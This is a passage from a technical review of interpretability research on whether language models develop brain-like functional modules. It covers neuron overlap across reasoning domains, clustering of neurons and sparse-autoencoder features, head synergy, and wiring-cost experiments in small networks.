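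Han and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-32B for a free-form answer about how a rubber band left in a hot car for days would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the language neurons to zero, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. When they instead set the physical reasoning neurons to zero, it wrote grammatically but drew wrong conclusions. This is a single question, and the effect became visible only with the top 5% of neurons for each domain.

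### Shared vocabulary, templates and answers

Tasks in the same domain also use similar wording. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. Neurons that respond to a topic could therefore produce the same clusters as neurons that do the reasoning.

To test this, Han and colleagues measured how similar the tasks' prompts were in four ways, and clustered the tasks by each measure.

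| Basis for clustering | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 |
| Meaning of whole prompts (SBERT) | 0.39 |
| Average meaning of the words (GloVe) | 0.36 |
| Shared vocabulary (TF-IDF) | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own input vectors | 0.04 |

None of the four measures of prompt similarity recovered the domains nearly as well as neuron overlap did. Han and colleagues then used regression to control for prompt similarity, and belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap whichever measure they used. The coefficient was between 0.38 and 0.47 with three of the measures, but 0.14 with SBERT, a small model that turns a sentence into a vector representing its meaning. SBERT is the best available measure of meaning, and a still better one might lower the coefficient further.

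All four controls apply only to the prompts, not the answers. The neurons were scored at the last token, just before the model writes its answer, so some of them may simply promote a type of answer, such as digits or words for emotions. Tasks with similar answers would then share neurons even if the model solved them differently.

The arithmetic tasks are evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. Four of them use digits, and four others pose the same kinds of problem in words, with answers such as "twenty-seven". Han and colleagues report that arithmetic tasks in different formats rely on the same neurons, even though their prompts and answers look quite different.

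The templates are harder to rule out as a cause of the overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks have the same layout, two solved examples followed by a new case, and three of the nine social tasks also give two solved examples. These similarities could raise the overlap among physical tasks and help explain why the physical domain has the most overlap with the other domains. Measures of meaning would capture them only in part. Comparing tasks from one domain with different layouts, and tasks from different domains with the same layout, would show how much the layout matters.

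A minimal pair also may not isolate the ability its task is named for. In three of the four logic tasks, the two prompts give the same premises and differ only in whether the model should choose the right conclusion or the wrong one. Patching finds the neurons that respond to this difference, which may be neurons that track the word "wrong". The neurons that derive the conclusion may behave the same way for both prompts, in which case patching would miss them.

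### The comparison with GPT-2

Han and colleagues also ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. They kept all 46 tasks, whether or not the model was good at them. If the structure came from the wording of the tasks, it should appear in GPT-2 too, since GPT-2 can represent the meanings of ordinary words.

GPT-2 got both prompts of a pair right 77% of the time in language, but only 3% in formal reasoning, 5% in physical reasoning and 9% in social reasoning. The three reasoning scores are far below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both prompts, which guarantees one mistake per pair.

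Neuron overlap in GPT-2 was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them. The standardized difference (Cohen's d) was 0.37, compared with at least 0.68 in every large model. Most of this difference came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.6, d fell to 0.17, and the difference was only borderline significant. Leaving out any other domain had no such effect. GPT-2 thus separates language from the three kinds of reasoning but does not clearly separate those three from one another.

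Han and colleagues conclude that the modular structure depends on being able to solve the tasks. The comparison with GPT-2 does show that the prompts alone don't produce the pattern in every model. But GPT-2 differs from the other models in many ways besides ability. It is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller, was trained on far less text and wasn't trained to follow instructions. A larger model might have neurons for subject matter or answer types that GPT-2 lacks.

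GPT-2's weak structure also has a technical explanation. When a model barely responds to the difference between two prompts, its activations for them are nearly the same, and the attribution scores may be mostly noise. Models of intermediate size that can solve some of the reasoning tasks but not others would be a more informative control.

### What the study leaves out

Han and colleagues examined only feed-forward neurons, so a model that used the same attention heads for all four domains could still have produced every result above. The evidence from retrieval heads suggests that one set of heads can serve many kinds of task. Scoring neurons only at the last token leaves a similar gap, because it misses work the model does while processing earlier parts of the prompt.

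The comparison with the brain also rests partly on assumption. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested brain responses to many of the 46 tasks. They assigned those tasks to domains based on what neuroscientists believe about each network in general. The formal reasoning label is especially loose, because the multiple demand network also responds to hard tasks that aren't formal.

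The tasks cluster into the four domains whether or not these labels are right about the brain, but the claim that models share the brain's organization depends on the labels being right. Han and colleagues propose using language models to predict which brain network a new task will engage. Scanning people's brains while they do the untested tasks would test both these predictions and the labels.

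"Organization" here also has a narrower meaning than in anatomy. The brain's networks are in different places, while the model's neurons for all four domains are mixed together in the same layers. Techno-Science's *AI systems develop specialized regions like our brains*, a news summary of the study, explains that the comparison concerns functional organization, despite the word "regions" in its title. It also describes the neurons as ones that tasks activate. The study ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, so a neuron could be active in every domain and still be selected for only one.

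### Why the result is clearer than Hanna and colleagues'

Hanna and colleagues reported a median overlap of 0.15 between two grammar circuits and 0.11 between a grammar circuit and a functional one. The language tasks in Han and colleagues' study overlap no more than that with one another (0.10 on average), but they hardly overlap with reasoning tasks (0.01 on average).

One likely cause of the difference is how much of the model each method selects. Hanna and colleagues kept adding edges until a circuit recovered 85% of the model's performance, so their circuits include many parts with small effects. Han and colleagues selected only the top 0.1% of neurons, whether or not these were enough for the task. When they widened the selection to 5%, within-domain overlap was only 1.4 times cross-domain overlap, the same ratio as between Hanna and colleagues' two medians. Percentages of neurons and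 of edges aren't equivalent, but both studies find weak separation when they count many parts. Only Han and colleagues examined the few most important parts separately.

Measured overlap also depends on the type of component compared. In Hanna and colleagues' main analysis, every circuit included all the feed-forward layers, each treated as a single node. Comparing individual neurons removes this source of overlap.

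Hanna and colleagues also ran a finer analysis of what they call neurons, but these were coordinates of each component's output, not the hidden neurons that Han and colleagues studied. There is less reason to expect distinct functions in such coordinates than in hidden neurons. The circuits in the finer analysis also made up roughly a quarter of the model, about the same share as the circuits made of whole components. The finer analysis therefore doesn't show what the most important hidden neurons in those models would have looked like.

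Model size is a weaker explanation. Hanna and colleagues used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and Han and colleagues' were several times larger. But among the six larger models, separation between domains didn't increase with size. Within-domain overlap was 3.5 times cross-domain overlap in the 24-billion-parameter Mistral, 5.9 times in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo and 4.3 times in the 123-billion-parameter Mistral. Size could still matter below 24 billion parameters, where GPT-2 is the only data point.

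The choice of tasks probably contributes too. Hanna and colleagues' five functional tasks had little in common, ranging from naming capitals to tracking objects in boxes. Han and colleagues' domains are more uniform, and some of their tasks are closely related, such as addition in digits and addition in words. This can explain high overlap within the reasoning domains, but not the separation of language from reasoning. Han and colleagues' eight language tasks include counterparts to all five of Hanna and colleagues' grammar tasks, and two of these counterparts come directly from the earlier study.

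The two studies' findings on language are more similar than their headlines suggest. In the abstract of their published article, Hanna and colleagues conclude that grammar tasks share a set of mechanisms, though not every task needs all of them. This is consistent with Han and colleagues' finding that two language tasks share about 18% of their top neurons. Neither result resembles the uniform response of the brain's language network.

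*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* draws a more cautious comparison with brains. It reports distinct clusters of modules in language models but not the highly localized specialization seen in some biological systems, and it likens this pattern to the more distributed organization of bird and small mammal brains.

### Energy cost and interference

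Han and colleagues conclude that an energy cost isn't necessary for specialization, since the models became specialized without one.

This inference is sound, and the same reasoning would apply to wiring cost. But it doesn't show that energy played no part in the brain, since the same trait can have different causes in different systems. Han and colleagues allow for this possibility.

They go further and compare their result to convergent evolution. Bats and whales evolved echolocation separately, which suggests that it is a good solution to a common problem. They argue that finding specialization in both brains and language models similarly suggests it may be a general property of intelligent systems. But brains and language models are less independent than bats and whales, because the models learn from text that people wrote. People may write differently about numbers, objects and feelings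 partly because of how their brains are organized, so some of the structure in the models could come from the text.

Han and colleagues propose interference as an alternative to energy for explaining functional specialization. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may need to narrow down the suspects, understand their motives and work out the path of a bullet while parsing the sentence. If these computations share neurons, they can disrupt one another in two ways.

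Tasks that share weights can interfere with each other during learning. Suppose two tasks share a weight w, and their losses are (w − 2)² and w². At w = 1, both losses are 1. A small training step for the first task might move w to 1.2, which lowers the first loss to 0.64 but raises the second to 1.44. The next step for the second task would undo the first task's gain. If each task had its own weight, both losses could reach zero.

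The second is during processing, when one piece of information distorts another. Suppose a model needs to track two quantities, a and b. It could store a + b in one neuron and a − b in another, and recover a by averaging them. This works if the neurons pass on their inputs unchanged, but a ReLU neuron turns negative values into zero. If a is 1 and b is 2, the neurons hold 3 and 0 instead of 3 and −1, and the average is 1.5 instead of 1. With a neuron for each quantity, the model would recover both correctly.

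The example also shows that avoiding interference doesn't fully explain why a model would use separate neurons. It requires separate combinations of neurons, but those combinations can share neurons. Only the nonlinear function favors separate neurons, and how strongly it does so depends on the function.

Han and colleagues present interference as a possible explanation and say that it may be sufficient on its own. They examined only finished models, so they couldn't see whether training on one domain disrupted another, or whether the domains' neurons moved apart as a result.

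Low overlap between domains is not evidence of interference either. In a model with more than a million neurons, tasks that each used a random 0.1% of them would share almost none, even if training did nothing to separate them. The overlap between domains is about 60 times that chance level. The main thing to explain is why tasks in the same domain share so many neurons. The simplest explanation is that they need some of the same computations, and that training reuses neurons that already perform them. Interference might still limit this reuse, but whether it does can't be determined from the overlap figures.

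A direct test would have to follow models during training. Researchers could measure how often an update that improves one domain makes another worse, then check whether the neurons involved later separate. They could also vary how often the training text combines different kinds of reasoning, much as Aoyama and colleagues varied repetition to study induction heads. If interference is the cause, neurons should separate more in models that must combine several kinds of reasoning in the same passage than in models trained on each kind in a different document. As of early October 2026, no other group appears to have published such a test, a replication or a critique of the study, and the public response seems to be mainly news summaries.

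## Modules found without choosing the functions in advance

Han and colleagues compared 46 tasks they had already sorted into four domains, and Zhang, Zeng and colleagues looked for three functions in T5. Neither group could have found a module for something that wasn't on its list. If a model used one set of neurons for short questions and another for non-English text, both groups would have missed them.

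Researchers can also record a model's activity on many kinds of text, group the parts that behave alike, and only then work out what each group does. They still choose the texts, the measure of activity and usually the number of groups, so human categories can influence the results through those choices.

An early proposal, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), computes the gradient of a model's error on each token with respect to the weights, then clusters tokens with similar gradients. Predictions that rely on different parts of the model should have gradients that barely overlap, so each cluster is meant to reveal one skill. The method assumes that each prediction uses a single skill, which the paper calls likely unrealistic, and it doesn't identify which parts of the model perform the skill.

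### Sorting neurons and texts together

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped the feed-forward neurons of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, into modules that can span the whole model. *MoEfication*, by contrast, splits one layer at a time. For each neuron i and text j, the researchers averaged the size of the neuron's activation over the text. They then rescaled these averages to give A_ij, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for each neuron across all texts.

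A module k consists of a set of neurons U_k and a set of texts S_k, and every neuron and every text belongs to exactly one module. The best division into K modules is the one that maximizes

L = ξ × B

ξ = Σ_k Σ_(i in U_k, j in S_k) A_ij / Σ_k |U_k| |S_k|

B = K / Σ_k (1 / (|U_k| |S_k|))

The first factor, ξ, is the average activity of neurons on the texts in their own module. The second, B, is larger when the modules are closer to equal in size. With 100 neurons and 100 texts, two modules of 50 neurons and 50 texts each give a B of 2,500. If one module has 90 of each and the other has 10 of each, B is only about 198.

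There are far too many possible divisions to try them all, so Yu and colleagues used an algorithm they call IterD:

1. Start from an ordinary clustering of the neurons and texts.
2. Go through the neurons one by one, moving each to the module that gives the highest L.
3. Do the same for the texts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing moves.

They compared IterD with five standard clustering methods. Besides L, they measured how well the modules reflect human categories. They represented each text by the average activity of each module, so 10 modules give 10 numbers, and trained a linear classifier to predict from these numbers which of seven categories the text came from. Random guessing would be right 14% of the time. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with L in millions.

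| Modules | L, IterD | L, best other method | Accuracy, IterD | Accuracy, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.6 | 43.9 | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 16.9 | 75.4% | 73.4% |
| 15 | 13.8 | 7.7 | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| 20 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 81.8% | 79.9% |

IterD was the only method designed to maximize L, so its large lead on L is unsurprising. The classifier is a fairer test, and IterD leads by about 2 points on it with 10 or 20 modules. Most of the information about a text's category is available from any sensible grouping of the neurons.

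### What would make the separation informative

Yu and colleagues also show that each module's neurons are active on the module's own texts and much less active on the others, which they take as evidence that the modules are functionally disentangled. But their objective rewards separation, so separated groups are expected. Each neuron also averages 0 over all texts, so a neuron above average on its own texts must be below average on the rest. With five equal groups of texts, their reported ξ of 0.445 implies an average of about −0.11 on the other texts.

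The objective also largely determined the modules' sizes. With about 530,000 neurons and 7,000 texts, five equal modules would have a B of about 148 million, and IterD's modules reached 145 million. If the model had one large module and several small ones, this method would probably miss them.

The result would mean more next to a null model, which is data without the structure in question, analysed in the same way. There are several candidates:

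- Shuffling each neuron's values across the texts removes any tendency for neurons to be active together. This is easy to beat. Sorting shuffled neurons into five modules would give a ξ of only about 0.03.
- Artificial data could keep the correlations between neurons but contain no distinct groups. Suppose every neuron tracks one continuous quantity, such as how technical a text is, and half the neurons become more active as it rises and half less. If the quantity is normally distributed, splitting the texts in the middle gives two equal modules with a ξ of about 0.80, although nothing in the data separates into groups.
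- An untrained model would show how much of the structure comes from the texts alone, since code and poetry use different tokens and would activate even random neurons differently.

Yu and colleagues tried none of these. They also kept only texts that clearly belonged to one of the seven categories, such as coding, translation or ethical reasoning, and took 1,200 from each. A method that finds groups in such a collection may be recovering the categories the researchers used to select the texts.

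Even so, the modules differ from the seven categories. To label them, Yu and colleagues gave a language model the texts that activated each module most. In one division into five modules, two responded to creative writing and competitive programming. The other three responded to prompts that assign the model a role, to short direct requests, and to text in languages other than English. These three labels describe the form of a request, and a study that began with a list of abilities would probably not have included them.

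Modules for programming, mathematics and writing appeared whether there were 10, 15 or 20 modules in total. They match Han and colleagues' four domains only loosely. Han and colleagues' formal domain covers both arithmetic and code, which Yu and colleagues found in separate but related modules. No module corresponds to physical or social reasoning, probably because none of the seven categories tests them. Yu and colleagues ablated nothing, so they showed that the neurons in each module respond selectively to certain texts, but not whether the model needs them for those texts. Researchers could compare the two sets of results directly by running IterD on Qwen2.5-32B, which Han and colleagues studied, counting how many of the most important arithmetic neurons are in the same module, and then ablating that module.

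### Clusters of sparse-autoencoder features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which blurs any grouping of them. Researchers try to avoid this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train after the language model is finished. It learns a large set of directions in the residual stream, called features, and approximates each stream vector x as a sum of a few of them:

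x ≈ b + Σ_f a_f d_f

Here d_f is the direction of feature f, a_f is its activation, and b is a constant vector. At any one time, a_f is zero for most features. Unlike a head or a neuron, a feature is not a component of the model, and different autoencoders can divide the same stream into different features.

*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) used 50,000 documents to find groups of features, called "lobes", that tend to be active in the same documents. Features in the same lobe also point in similar directions. Because the grouping did not use directions, this is better evidence for the lobes than a high score on the objective that produced them. However, similarity in direction does not show where in the network the model computes the features. The analysis is also descriptive and includes no ablation. Because the features are grouped by document, the lobes are more likely to match kinds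 of text than abilities such as physical reasoning.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped features from three models into what they call parcels, a term from brain mapping. They collected 45 capabilities and the matching benchmarks from 5,683 papers on language models, then recorded the features' activity on the benchmark answers. Their main model, Gemma2-2B, has 26 layers with 16,384 features each. After discarding features that were rarely active or barely selective, they assigned each remaining feature j to the parcel p with the lowest cost:

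J(j, p) = 1 − cos(z_j, μ_p) + 0.01 × D(j, p)

The vector z_j summarizes the feature's activity across the answers, μ_p is the average of these vectors in the parcel, and D is the average number of layers between the feature and the parcel's members. A parcel whose members are on average 10 layers away must therefore match the feature's activity better by 0.1 for the feature to be assigned to it. If parcels tend to stay within neighbouring layers, that is partly a result of the method.

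Sun and colleagues tried between 10 and 300 parcels and chose 270. They scored each number of parcels by combining a statistical measure of clustering, weighted 40%, with a language model's ratings of how good and how distinct the parcels' descriptions were, weighted 60%. They rescaled each part using its lowest and highest values among the candidates, so the score can identify the best candidate but can't show that the features form distinct groups.

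Sun and colleagues matched parcels across Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B by their written descriptions, then tested whether a parcel's activity predicted that of its match on new examples. The predictions were substantially better than for random pairs, and they call the organization partly conserved. Matched parcels can predict each other's activity without having the same boundaries. Two parcels described as "geography" will both respond to questions about countries, even if one also contains half of what is in the other model's history parcel.

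Sun and colleagues also found that suppressing the parcels most strongly linked to a capability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels. Suppressing a given parcel also impaired related capabilities more than unrelated ones. This is evidence of selective causal effects, with two reservations. First, they had defined the links partly by how much the same kind of intervention changed the answers, so some of the difference follows from the definition. Second, suppression was harsher than an ablation because it subtracted each feature's highest recorded activation everywhere, whatever its current value. If a feature is at 2 and its maximum is 10, an ablation removes 2 and this method removes 10, which may put the model in an unnatural state.

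In one intervention, strengthening the parcels that were more active when Gemma2-2B refused harmful requests, and weakening those that were more active when it complied, raised its refusal rate on one benchmark from 38.3% to 98.6%. These parcels clearly influence refusal, but the refusal rate doesn't measure their separability, which depends on whether the model could still do everything else equally well.

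Most parcels, labeled for example "Country Identification" or "Contradiction Analysis", are much narrower than Han and colleagues' domains. Sun and colleagues add a broad hierarchy from perception to application, but they assigned the capabilities to its levels themselves, guided by a scheme from education research. They describe the capabilities as distributed rather than localized in modules.

### Predicting brain activity from the parcels

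Sun and colleagues then used the parcels to predict brain scans of people listening to stories. They fitted a linear model on all but one of the stories and used it to predict the brain's response to the remaining story from the activity of all 270 parcels. The average correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.407 across ten language-related areas of cortex. The best alternative, which used Gemma2-2B's ordinary internal vectors, reached 0.367, and the older model BERT reached 0.219. The parcels explained about 17% of the variance, compared with about 13% for the best alternative.

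The comparison doesn't show that the grouping caused the improvement, because the parcels also differ from the ordinary vectors in other ways. They are built from sparse features, combine many layers, and supply 270 numbers instead of 2,304, which can help when there is little data to fit. The comparison didn't include 270 random groups of the same features, which would have isolated the effect of the grouping. Such a control can change the conclusion. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that a random 1% of units predicted the brain's language network about as well as the selected 1%.

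*Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models* (2024) also links groups of artificial neurons to brain networks through their activity over time, in BERT and three generations of Llama. It reports that the brain-like organization is more pronounced in more capable models. But it covers only four models, which also differ in size, age and training text, so it is hard to tell whether capability is the reason.

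### Networks found with a method from brain imaging

The parcels and Yu and colleagues' modules don't overlap, but brain areas can take part in several networks. Neuroscientists often look for such networks in fMRI data with independent component analysis, which treats each recorded signal as a mixture of a few independent source signals:

x_i(t) = Σ_k A_ik s_k(t)

Here x_i(t) is the activity at location i and time t, s_k is source signal k, and the weight A_ik is how strongly source k contributes at location i. The locations with the largest weights for a source form a network.

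Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied this method to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B, with tokens in place of moments in time. Their "neurons" are the output coordinates of each feed-forward layer, and GPT-2 has 9,216 in total. They extracted ten template networks from 100 texts, then analysed 100 other texts one by one and counted the networks that overlapped a template by more than 0.2. They did this for news, encyclopedia articles, maths problems and computer code.

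Across the four kinds of text, there were 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen and 19 in ChatGLM. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks from a short text are too few to reproduce the templates. The results would fit equally well if larger models had no stable networks of this kind. Using longer texts and extracting more networks would help to decide between the two explanations. *FNF* (2026) uses a related method and reports that each family of models has its own networks, which are distinctive enough to identify the family. If so, these networks depend on a particular model's training and don't reflect a general way of dividing up the work.

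Liu and colleagues also masked the networks. The table shows GPT-2's accuracy on four tasks for which they had fine-tuned it.

| Task | Intact | Random 15% masked | Ten networks masked (under 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
| News topic | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| Acceptable sentences | 77.8% | 73.8% | 57.7% |
| Paraphrase | 79.4% | 79.4% | 73.8% |

The networks matter far more than random coordinates. But Hanna and colleagues' outlier objection is stronger here than it was for the language localizer, because a coordinate with larger swings in activity also gets larger weights A_ik and is more likely to be counted in a network. Masking the ten networks may therefore have removed the coordinates with the largest swings. A random 15% should also include some of these, but perhaps too few to break the model. In Qwen, masking the networks lowered accuracy to zero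 on five of seven tasks, well below guessing, which suggests the model could no longer write a usable answer. Liu and colleagues report random masking only for GPT-2.

In the reverse experiment, they kept only the coordinates that belonged to some network. With 256 networks, which covered 1,281 coordinates or 14% of the total, GPT-2 still classified 86.0% of news items correctly. As with *MoEfication*, this shows that one task needs only a small part of the model, but not that different networks handle different tasks. The effects of masking single networks on news classification ranged from less than 1 point to almost 29, but a test of specialization would need to mask the same networks on other tasks. Without that test, the networks can't be compared with the domains found in task-based studies.

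### Synergy and redundancy between heads

Another line of work sorts attention heads by how they share information, whatever the information is about. Suppose two heads, X1 and X2, both carry information about some target Y. Redundancy is the information that either head provides alone, and synergy is the information that only the two together provide. The rest is unique to one head. Mutual information I(Y; X) measures how many bits X reveals about Y, but it can't separate these parts without a further rule. A common choice is

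redundancy = min(I(Y; X1), I(Y; X2))

from which it follows that

synergy = I(Y; X1, X2) − max(I(Y; X1), I(Y; X2))

Coin tosses show how this works.

| X1 and X2 | Target Y | Bits from X1 | Bits from X2 | Bits from both | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one toss | The toss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two separate tosses | Whether they match | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two separate tosses | Both results | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

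The first two rows fit the intuitive meanings of "redundancy" and "synergy". In the last row, the tosses have nothing in common and don't need to be combined, but the rule still gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy. Two attention heads that do unrelated jobs could therefore seem both redundant and synergistic.

In *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a version in which the target is the state of the same two heads at the next token. They reduced each head's output vector to its length, one number per token, which discards its direction. They averaged each head's synergy and redundancy with other heads while Qwen3-8B solved school maths problems, then ranked the heads by the difference between the two averages. The middle layers, roughly 11 to 23, were mostly synergistic, and the early and late layers were mostly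 redundant. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) had already ranked heads this way across six categories of task and several models.

According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), the human cortex has a similar gradient, with redundancy highest in sensory and motor areas and synergy highest in networks linked to higher cognition. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) finds part of the pattern with a different measure. In the first layer of three models, including GPT-2 and BERT, every group of three heads it examines is redundant.

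This division does not separate the heads into functional modules in the usual sense. Zhang, Shen and colleagues treated the heads as a network, with links weighted by synergy or by redundancy. The redundancy network had the higher modularity score Q, while the synergy network was better connected overall, with short paths between most heads. They credit the synergistic heads with abstract reasoning, which makes the least modular part of the model the most important on their account.

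The ablations removed heads cumulatively, starting with the most synergistic, starting with the most redundant, or in random order. Removing the most synergistic heads first caused by far the largest performance loss, "up to 400 percent". Accuracy can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure presumably refers to a several-fold rise in an error measure, but the paper doesn't give the underlying scores. *Claims of emergence in AI* also reports that losing synergistic heads disproportionately hurts performance on complex tasks.

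Position in the model could explain much of this. Most synergistic heads are in the middle layers, and Zhang, Shen and colleagues found that skipping a whole middle layer disturbs later processing more than skipping an early or late one. Random heads from the middle layers would therefore be a stronger control than random heads from all layers. The experiments also used only maths and reasoning tasks, so they can't show whether these heads specialize in reasoning or contribute to everything the model does. Nor do they compare any of Han and colleagues' domains with the others.

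Zhang, Shen and colleagues also report that the two kinds of head are mixed on easy science questions and form separate clusters on hard ones, which they call a phase transition. Two levels of difficulty are too few to show a kink or a jump. They suggest that the model avoids specializing on easy questions in order to save energy, much as the brain varies its use of glucose. Their measure of energy for layer l is

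E = (‖x_l‖ / ‖x_(l−1)‖) × (1 − cos(x_l, x_(l−1)))

which is larger when the layer changes the direction of the stream more. It is highest in the middle layers. But a dense transformer performs the same operations on each token whether a layer changes the stream a lot or hardly at all, so a low value of E saves nothing. The measure describes where the model changes its representation most, and it gives no reason to think that transformers face the energy constraint that brains do.

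## Networks trained with a cost on connections

Researchers train the same kind of network with and without a brain-like constraint to find out what the constraint adds, since the specialized parts found in ordinary transformers don't show this. Most of these comparisons use small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their hidden neurons' activity back in at the next step.

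### Functional and anatomical modules

*Growing Brains* uses a recurrent network of 400 hidden neurons for the comparison. The network learned 20 tasks inspired by animal experiments. The tasks share subtasks, so a network can reuse the same neurons for several tasks. The researchers measured how much each neuron's activity varied during each task and clustered neurons with similar patterns of variation across tasks.

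Recurrent networks trained on such tasks can develop these functional clusters without any constraint. They lack anatomical modularity, in which neurons with the same function are also strongly connected and close together. To produce both, the researchers used brain-inspired modular training, the method that *Seeing is Believing* had proposed. It places the hidden neurons on a 20-by-20 grid inside a square with sides of length 1 and minimizes

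loss = prediction error + λ (Σ |w| + A Σ D_ij |w_ij|)

The first sum covers all the weights and biases. The second covers only the connections between hidden neurons, and D_ij is the horizontal plus the vertical distance between neurons i and j. In the main experiment, A was 1 and λ was 0.00001. Neighbours on the grid are 0.05 apart, so a weight of 0.5 between them adds 0.5 × (1 + 0.05) = 0.525 to the sum in brackets. The same weight between opposite corners, which are 1.9 apart, adds 1.45. Spreading a job over several connections doesn't reduce this penalty as it would reduce weight decay, because this penalty uses absolute values rather than squares.

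Gradient descent on this loss can get stuck. If a useful neuron is far from the neurons it works with, moving its function to a closer neuron would mean weakening good connections before their replacements exist. The method therefore also swaps the positions of two neurons, along with all their connections, when this reduces the connection penalty. A swap doesn't change the network's output, because a neuron's position affects only the penalty.

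After training, about 100 of the 400 neurons still mattered, and they were concentrated in the middle of the grid. Strong connections were mostly short. A second peak at a distance of about 0.6 probably came from connections between modules.

The researchers measured anatomical modularity by the share of isolated neurons, which have no neighbour from their own functional cluster, and by the average area that a cluster occupies. They compared each network with 10,000 versions of it with the positions of the important neurons shuffled. In networks trained with the distance penalty, both measures were significantly lower than in the shuffled versions. Networks trained without a penalty, or with a penalty that ignored distance, showed no such difference.

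Without a distance penalty, a neuron's position has no effect on training, so neurons with the same function were not going to cluster. The result with the penalty is more informative. The penalty contains no information about the tasks, so neurons with the same function presumably ended up together because they were strongly connected.

The grouping didn't make the networks worse at their tasks. On the two-dimensional grid, the distance penalty gave lower error for a given wiring length than the penalty that ignored distance. With the neurons arranged along a line, the two penalties did about equally well, including on a harder set of 84 tasks.

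*Growing Brains* also argues that anatomical modules should last longer than functional clusters. Functional clusters may reflect correlations in the inputs and could disappear when those correlations change, while modules in the wiring would remain available for new tasks. The experiments don't test this, because the tasks stay the same throughout training.

Small networks don't always form functional modules without a constraint. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* used a memory task with two independent channels. Without a constraint, the same neurons responded to both channels (mixed selectivity). The networks specialized when training also minimized the information shared between two groups of neurons, and the functional division appeared before the structural one. This supports the strong disanalogy argument's premise about unconstrained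 networks, at least for one small network and task, although the constraint was on information, not wiring.

### Sparse wiring without specialization

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested whether sparsely connected modules, which a wiring cost might produce, also have separate functions. They fixed the wiring in advance, building each network from two sub-networks of 100 neurons. Every neuron was connected to all the others in its own sub-network, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between the two sub-networks existed.

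Each sub-network received one handwritten digit. The whole network had to return one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. In a modular solution, each sub-network recognizes its own digit and sends the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

The modularity score Q follows directly from p. For every connection inside a sub-network there are p connections between them, so a share 1/(1 + p) of all connections is internal. Random wiring would make half of them internal, which gives

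Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

The score can't exceed 0.5 with two equal modules.

Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways:

- For the bottleneck measure, they passed each sub-network's output through only five neurons, then retrained the final connections to name one of the digits. A specialized sub-network should do well on its own digit and badly on the other.
- For the weight-mask measure, they searched for the 5% of weights that best recognized one digit and counted how many were in each sub-network.
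- For the correlation measure, they compared a sub-network's activity on pairs of inputs that had one digit in common.

They scored each sub-network by subtracting its accuracy on the other digit from its accuracy on its own digit, then dividing by the sum of the two. With accuracies of 90% on its own digit and 30% on the other, for example, the score is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. A fully specialized sub-network scores 1.

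| Possible connections present (p) | Connections each way | Q | Specialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 | Little or none |
| 18% | about 1,800 | 0.35 | Little or none |
| 11% | 1,100 | 0.40 | The weight-mask score begins to rise substantially |
| 1% | 100 | 0.49 | The other two scores begin to rise |

Two of the three measures stayed low until the network had lost 99% of its connections between modules. For comparison, the networks that Clune and colleagues evolved with a connection cost had a Q of 0.42. The maximum value of Q depends on the number of modules, so the thresholds don't carry over exactly, but a score in that range clearly doesn't guarantee separate functions.

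In their later study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, the same researchers used modules of 25 neurons and somewhat different measures, including the ablation of a whole module. Specialization was again weak even when Q was above 0.4. It also depended on the task and on how the modules received their inputs:

- When the two digits were often the same, the modules specialized less, because either digit already revealed a lot about the other.
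- When the modules received letters from two separate sets, they specialized more.
- When each module saw only its own input, the number of connections between the modules mattered most.
- When both modules saw both inputs, the size of the modules mattered most. They divided the work only when a single module was too small to recognize both digits.

Specialization also changed while a network was running. In densely connected networks, it dropped as soon as the modules exchanged information, because each module could then also identify the other's digit.

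Han and colleagues found separate sets of neurons for different domains in models with up to 123 billion parameters. If scarce resources drive specialization, large models with capacity to spare should specialize little. The finding could still fit that explanation, since a language model has to learn far more than two digits and may be short of capacity even at that size.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) similarly reports that forcing a network's weights into clusters didn't give the clusters meaningful roles, and that it lowered the network's accuracy. Making groups of neurons compete for inputs did produce specialized groups, with accuracy close to that of an ordinary network.

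### A price on larger experts

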